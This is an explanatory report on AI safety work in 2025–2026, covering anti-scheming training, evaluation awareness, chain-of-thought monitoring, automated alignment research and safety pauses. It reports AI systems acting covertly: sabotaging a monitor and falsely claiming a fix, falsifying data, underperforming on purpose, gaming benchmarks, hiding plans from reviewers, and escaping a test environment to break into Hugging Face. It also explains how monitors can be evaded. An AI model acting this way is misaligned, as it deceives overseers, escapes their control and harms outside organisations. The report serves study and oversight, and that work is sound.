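Jailbreak defences deal with misuse, in which a person tries to get harmful help from a model. They do little about misalignment, in which the model itself has an unwanted aim. OpenAI lists misuse and misalignment as separate causes of harmful cyber actions by Astra.

A filter can block a forbidden recipe regardless of why the model wrote it, so it offers some protection in both cases. But a misaligned model could do harm without touching a forbidden subject. In Anthropic's auditing test, one of the saboteurs disabled a safety monitor and reported that it had fixed it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend their method to misaligned behaviour. The filters would then need examples that distinguish false reports from honest ones, even though the two may be worded identically.

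Astra shows that one of the two problems can improve while the other gets worse. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra refuses far more forbidden cyber requests than its predecessor. But in September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

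The filters also protect only models that a company runs on its own computers. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters, and cheap, basic techniques can remove its trained refusals. The developer can't repair copies that other people already hold. The institute sees early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills, but it is unclear how precisely or how well this works.

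For now, the institute expects good defences on the leading models mainly to give governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. They may not have long. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its V4 model, which it said was three to six months behind the leading models.

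## Training models not to act covertly

Jailbreak filters screen for forbidden subjects, so they do little to stop a model from deceiving the people it works for. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published an attempt to train models not to do this. The training greatly reduced deception in tests, but they also found evidence that some of the improvement might come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

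OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. It compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks, so that he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more skilled.

The models of 2025 were not capable of elaborate schemes, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. For example, a model that damages a customer's database while fixing something else has acted covertly if it knowingly leaves the damage out of its report, but has only made a mistake if it reports it. A model may act covertly just to make its work on one task look better, without any lasting secret goal, so the measure includes a good deal of ordinary dishonesty as well as any scheming.

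Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* reports covert behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, including lies, sabotage of useful work and deliberate underperformance in tests. OpenAI said the failures it saw most often in real use were cruder, such as a model falsely claiming to have finished a task. It had no evidence that its released models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

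### Teaching a model to reason from principles

Penalising a model whenever it deceives someone also rewards deception that goes unnoticed, because a developer can only penalise the deception it detects. Like a person punished for cheating, the model may become honest or may just become more careful. Both changes would look the same in a test, and a more capable model would be better at hiding its deception.

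OpenAI hoped to avoid this with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The main rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception, direct or indirect. The model had to report any violation and treat doubtful acts as violations. If it could not do a task within the rules, it had to refuse and tell someone. Other principles required it to share its reasoning and intentions with people, ask them about ambiguous cases, and make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or good causes.

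According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training combined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning. The researchers also included ordinary requests that the model should accept, because a model that refused everything would avoid deception but be useless. After training, the models quoted the principles in their chains of thought and applied them to the task.

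The researchers trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models this way, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. To find out whether the models had learned a general principle or only how to behave in the training exercises, they ran 26 evaluations, which included more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers built the evaluations independently, using different methods and covering different uses of the models.

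OpenAI led most of the training, and Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis. This is better than a developer evaluating its own work, but the separation was incomplete because Apollo also built some of the training environments and both teams had access to the training and test data.

### What improved and what remained

Before the training, o3 acted covertly in 13% of the tests, and afterwards in 0.4%. The rate for o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. Both rates fell about thirtyfold in situations that the researchers had deliberately made unlike the training, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the models learned something general.

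The gain was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use. OpenAI has an internal test of realistic prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by saying it has fixed a user's code when it has not. The training reduced deception in this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of a little more than half. These prompts are likely to tempt a model, so the figures do not measure how often it deceives people across all conversations. OpenAI also measured deception differently here and warns against comparing the two results directly. It does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

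Some of the remaining failures were serious, and they showed that references to honesty in a model's chain of thought did not prove it would be honest. The Decoder reports that models sometimes acted covertly while citing the principles correctly. At other times they misquoted the principles to justify their actions, or claimed that deception was necessary to achieve a stated goal.

Apollo argues that a good anti-scheming method should also work on a model that already has a bad goal. To test this, the researchers gave a model the goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied the anti-scheming training. The sabotage stopped but returned under prompts designed to elicit it, so the training had suppressed the goal without removing it.

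In another experiment, the researchers trained a model against covert action, then trained it further for performance alone. Covert actions became more common again, and the model mentioned the principles less often. A developer using this method would have to repeat it, or test for the behaviour again, each time it trained the model to be more capable.

Deception also persisted in later models. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to finish tasks or denied its own earlier actions, though it was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming.

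### When the models noticed the tests

After the anti-scheming training, both models wrote more often that they might be in a test. Apollo reports a rise from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. We cannot tell from the rate of covert actions alone how much of the improvement depended on the models suspecting a test.

To test whether the models behaved better because they thought they were being tested, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning and let them continue from the edited version. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the thought that the situation was a test, and rarer when they added it. Awareness of being tested was thus one cause of the good behaviour, and these models would probably act covertly more often in situations that seemed real to them.

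The size of the effect matters too. Suppose that every additional run in which a model mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action. The rise in awareness would then explain as much of the improvement as it possibly could:

| Model | Fall in covert actions | Rise in stated awareness | Most of the fall that the rise could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.6 points | 2.2 points | 17% |
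| o4-mini | 8.4 points | 4.6 points | 55% |

By this rough calculation, stated awareness of being tested cannot explain most of o3's improvement, though it might explain about half of o4-mini's. The calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same set of tests, and it leaves out any suspicion the models did not write down, which could have been much more common. The models improved less in realistic conversations, where they had less reason to suspect a test. Hidden awareness could partly explain this, but there are other possible explanations.

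Apollo reports a much larger rise in awareness from a different training run, which aimed only to make a model more capable and included no anti-scheming training. The rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore produce this awareness by itself, so a developer could leave out anti-scheming training and still end up with a model that recognises many of its tests. This rise is not evidence about the effect of anti-scheming training.

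Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Wiblin the same month that models may be improving at recognising tests faster than researchers are improving at designing them. OpenAI also expects models' awareness of being tested to keep growing if training methods stay the same.

### Why written reasoning gave hope

The researchers could study this problem only because the models' written reasoning showed when they suspected a test. OpenAI concluded that the field was unprepared for models that recognised tests and whose reasoning was unreadable, and urged developers to keep reasoning transparent until better methods existed.

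Two months earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had made a broader case for monitoring a model's chain of thought, calling it a new but fragile opportunity for safety. An automated monitor could read the model's reasoning as it worked and flag signs of bad intentions. The developer could then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or have a person look into it. Forty-one researchers wrote the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta writing as individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders of modern AI, endorsed it.

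The argument rests partly on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, calculates. For each token, information passes only upward through the network's layers, so a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers' worth of calculation in sequence before it must write a token. It can then read that token at the bottom layer and build on it, so the text serves as working memory.

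A model has to use written text to carry out a sufficiently long chain of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst things a model could do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning. If the model has to write the plan in words people understand, a monitor has a chance to find it.

Models can do short reasoning without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.5 could work out a small arithmetic problem entirely in its activations, and a model might do the same with a simple lie. Still, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. This habit has helped monitors, because misbehaving models have often written things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before acting. But training can change the habit, whereas models need to write down long reasoning because of how the network is designed.

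A monitor may miss what matters even if a model habitually writes out its reasoning or needs to do so. A model has to write down part of a long calculation, but the part that would reveal its intentions could stay in the activations. The model could also use words in ways that people don't understand. OpenAI and Apollo saw early signs of this in their experiment. The Decoder reports that chains of thought contained words such as "illusions" in a consistent but obscure private sense. Some harmful acts also need little thought, especially if people have already given the model access to important systems.

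For these reasons, Korbak and colleagues treat monitoring as an extra layer of safety. As with the Jacobian lens, finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than finding something, particularly when the task was easy enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

A monitor that often raises false alarms is still practical if the model can easily try again. Monitoring a model's chain of thought can also reveal problems with the tests themselves, such as when the model remembered the answer, failed because of a software bug, or knew it was being evaluated.

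### Why developers should not reward tidy thoughts

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer scores only the final answer. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to good answers, regardless of how it reads. It doesn't encourage the model to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought any more than out of its activations, because the developer doesn't penalise the model for showing one.

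That changes if the developer also scores the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a programming test, and training penalises that sentence. The model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop writing about it. Either would avoid the penalty, but in the second case the developer would have the same misconduct without the warning.

Developers can also influence a model's reasoning unintentionally. Training a model to give answers that look good may affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A penalty for long chains of thought may teach it to skip steps that a monitor needs. Developers may read the reasoning to find cheating, fix the exercises where they found it, and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose reasoning does not reveal their cheating.

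Korbak and colleagues identify two dangers that would exist even if developers didn't interfere with the reasoning. With enough reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning might drift away from normal language, because nothing in the training requires it to be readable by people. New designs might also let models do long calculations internally, so they wouldn't need to write out their reasoning at all.

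They do not want a permanent ban on shaping the reasoning, because shaping it could sometimes make models think more safely. The anti-scheming experiment shows how hard the trade-off is. It taught models to reason about honesty in their chains of thought, and it greatly reduced covert actions. But a model that has learned to write about honesty may do so whatever it intends, which may make its reasoning less informative to a monitor. The paper accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little readability for a large improvement in alignment.

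A developer has to measure readability to make such decisions. Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies measure it regularly, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account before training or releasing a model. If readability fell during training, for example, a company could go back to an earlier version.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to begin. A language model grades the chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades can reveal a gradual decline in either, but they would be less useful if a model wrote a clear and complete argument that differed from its real reasoning.

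### How readable reasoning is now

The early results were good. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published more than 14,000 tasks that test whether a model can control how it writes its chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time over long passages, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Models with so little control over their written reasoning seemed unlikely to hide much in it.

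This reassurance lasted about six months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The card for GPT-6 Astra's November successor, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests.

OpenAI's evidence about Astra comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra hides its intentions in normal work. The company considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal programming work, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

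A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model's reasoning is less readable, because the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour. Suppose that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 of those cases, but it caught only 45 cases with Astra. Astra might have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 90% of cases, or 100 times, with the monitor catching half as many as before. This is less of a problem if the monitor relied little on the chain of thought, since it could detect some misbehaviour from the actions alone. Astra also did better than Sol in tests of whether it respected security limits and stayed within its authority, which makes it more likely that its behaviour did improve.

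GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Doing so deliberately would meet the definition of a covert action that OpenAI and Apollo used in 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that OpenAI is investigating the cause. The omissions may be careless rather than deliberate, but a manager who relied on the report would be equally misinformed.

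Readable reasoning has also helped investigators understand a real attack by agents that had tried to cover their tracks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the independent investigation, wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

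Model design may be starting to change in the way Korbak and colleagues feared. Press reports in September said that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token. This lets a model do more sequential computation without writing anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the original report confused, but Infobae notes that he gave no details. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

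OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought readable is still a core goal of its research, but that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures readability during training and before release, as the 2025 paper recommended, and treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection. The blogger thezvi sees no plan to reverse the decline and expects chain-of-thought monitors to soon be of little use where they matter most. He accepts that, for now, a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

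The decline also makes the anti-scheming result harder to build on. The researchers read and edited the suspicions of being tested that o3 and o4-mini wrote down, and found that both models behaved better when they suspected a test. If they repeated the experiment on a model that wrote down fewer of its suspicions, they might see the same thirtyfold improvement but have no good way to tell how much of it was real.

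## AI systems that carry out alignment research

Safety methods can go out of date quickly. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became less reliable little more than a year after researchers recommended it. Few people can do the work of repairing such a method or finding another. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing more of the research that makes AI more capable. If safety research depended on human hours, it would fall further behind with every new model. Optimists hope that the same systems can do safety research too, so that both kinds of research speed up together.

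AI already does much of the routine work in alignment research. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard experiments mostly by itself, and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools. Leike hopes for a model that can do the research itself and then help align its successors. Several experiments in 2026 tested how close current agents are to doing the research themselves.

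### Learning from a weaker teacher

One experiment used a problem called weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues had studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. To imitate this, researchers use a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

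1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure how well it does.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how good it could have been.

The student can surpass its teacher because it may already know how to do the task from pretraining, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring the ability out. Or it may just learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure which of these happened with the performance gap recovered:

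performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (strong − weak)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the large model scores 80 when it learns from correct answers, and the student scores 75 after learning from the teacher. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as the large model that learned from correct answers.

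Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this, so they can only do it on problems people have already solved. In image recognition tests, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered less of the gap as the teacher fell further behind it, which is a bad sign for human supervision of models far more capable than people.

### Nine agents and one number

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and learned from a teacher about an eighth of its size. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000.

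The agents had a large advantage in working time. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that particular test.

Results on new kinds of data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, still about double the human result there. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but also found that the agents' methods tend to depend on features of the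 models and data used to develop them.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Others extracted hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

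### Ten failures to fix

In August 2026 a second team gave agents the more practical job of training faults out of models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later gave it the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An earlier agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe in *A3*, had already reduced a few such faults, including political bias. The new study covered ten:

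| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when someone puts it under pressure |
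| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model that showed it clearly. Four AI "librarians" summarised the published research, and five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents could search the web and read each other's results and code. In each round, an agent proposed a method, wrote the program, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It could use almost any training technique except training on test data or copying answers from itself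 or another stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method scores zero if there is one benchmark it doesn't improve, so an agent can't do well by improving most benchmarks and neglecting the rest.

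Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

With the full sets, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The agents had been optimising those scores, so the researchers also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods usually did better in Petri audits too, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not merely train them to pass particular tests.

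Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method only to 5.7. The agents had kept raising their benchmark scores between the middle and the top of the leaderboard, but the audit detected no further gain. The results for prompt injection followed nearly the same pattern.

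The fixes also made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their tests were too small to detect losses smaller than about 11 points. They also did not test whether the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, which had partly undone OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions.

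The study's last test was closer to what Leike has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it could work directly on the audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only a small part of what a released model has to get right.

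### Catching agents that game the score

After the cheating in the earlier experiment, the researchers added several checks. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor searched the agent's code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The unseen benchmark was stored in a separate account that the agents had no permission to read.

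After the runs ended, another monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' chains of thought. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

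The true number may be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor noticed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models might not do this.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and the proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers carried out the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

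The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. People usually discover such problems the first time they run an experiment. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the study reports the best, so some of that method's success will be luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the top one would on average look about 8 points better than it was.

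In the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. These two methods were also very similar, since both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure.

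The agents clearly made it cheap to try many things. An hour of an agent's time cost about $4 in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. Giving some agents a human idea to start from made no difference to the results, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already given the agents a good deal of guidance by picking the failures and benchmarks and writing the rules.

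### When there was no score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to measure success by. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect that a model for tables of data has met data unlike what it was given before. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

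They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven experts polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

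The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulties. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and concluded that no such method had an advantage, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

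Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the problem was not limited to Claude. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and more capable models have come out since.

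The agents in both this study and the August study ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The two teams set up their agents differently, but the biggest difference was the task. In the August study, an agent learned within about an hour whether its latest idea had worked. In this study, an agent had to decide for itself what would count as an answer and when to start again.

### Hard fuzzy tasks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call a task crisp if people can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, are hard to judge because human judgement about them is often wrong in consistent ways.

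Leike admits that his team has made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although its supervision research focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which his team has reliable answers, so its methods have nothing to improve.

Alignment research contains more of these tasks than capabilities research does. Developers can measure a model's programming ability directly, but researchers can't safely do the same for catastrophic behaviour, so they have to interpret indirect tests. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety. Chen and colleagues share this worry because some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes.

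Leike thinks researchers can work around the problem, and he has several suggestions:

- **Work on what they can measure.** Agents can pursue the performance gap recovered, audit scores or a carefully written marking scheme. The August study supports this, but it also shows scores that kept rising after the audited behaviour had stopped improving.
- **Try many things and filter the results.** An agent with poor judgement can make up for it with volume when experiments are cheap. It still needs a good filter. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study were right to reject the drafts, but since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.
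- **Train models in research taste.** Taste here means a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers would have to supply examples of good taste, and on the hardest questions their own judgement is what nobody can rely on.
- **Leave the judgement to people.** Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. This is the best-supported suggestion, because agents have shown that they can do the engineering. If judgement takes 5% of the time and agents did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times faster. After that, people's judgement would set the pace, and they would have far more results to judge.

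He also suggests having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This would expose lucky results like those from the resubmitted models in the August study, but it would not help if every repetition contained the same mistake.

### When every researcher makes the same mistake

A commenter on Leike's post thinks that mistakes shared by copies of a model are a more serious obstacle than whether models have good enough taste. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice it. People can't solve this by checking only the fuzzy parts, because every stage of the work involves small judgements, even about which results to plot.

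If five reviewers each had a 20% chance of accepting a flawed experiment as sound, and their errors were independent, all five would accept it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Five copies of a model with the same blind spot could all accept it 20% of the time. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation even though four of the five reviews added no information.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety judgements could go badly wrong in this way even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone and every individual result is correct. A new model might pass ten different safety tests, for example, but if it recognised them as tests, all ten results could be misleading for the same reason. The researchers also argue that training agents to satisfy human reviewers will tend to leave the errors those reviewers are least likely to catch.

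The 2026 experiments give some support to the idea that copies think alike. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. The agents were following the most popular published research, as people often do, and using the same method does not mean they made the same mistakes. But the AI that checked their code and looked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it might have overlooked the same things they did.

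Using models from different companies would help, though perhaps less than hoped, since GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Opus 4.8's failures on the open research question. Human experts noticed those failures easily. It is much harder to find out whether the two models also share mistakes that experts would miss.

Leike's main answer is that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it is in their own field. So far this has been true. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding their agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect understanding to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to explain their work clearly. The amount of reading is already a problem. One person spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers from the August study would need about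 20 working weeks. In practice people would ask an AI which papers to read, and it might overlook the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the papers.

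## Training runs and releases halted on safety grounds

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model may have to stop training it or withhold it from release until the fault is fixed. Both are expensive for a company with rivals close behind. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for safety reasons, and OpenAI also withheld a model it had been preparing to release.

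### Break-ins during tests

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were mainly trying to cheat on the test, which makes this an extreme case of reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

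OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise the extent of this activity, so they fixed what they had found and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

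OpenAI already used monitors to read the chains of thought of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with a method it already used elsewhere.

Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among the three models involved. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, the earliest of which dated from April. It disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed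 a fourth incident.

### What the companies stopped in August

In response to the attack, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It locked away the research model chiefly responsible and resumed other work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold.

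Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had earlier taken a smaller step, suspending internal access to a research model built to work alone for very long periods, after employees saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. It wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

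A second reason for caution in August was the capability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The policy requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out this level after early tests, so it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

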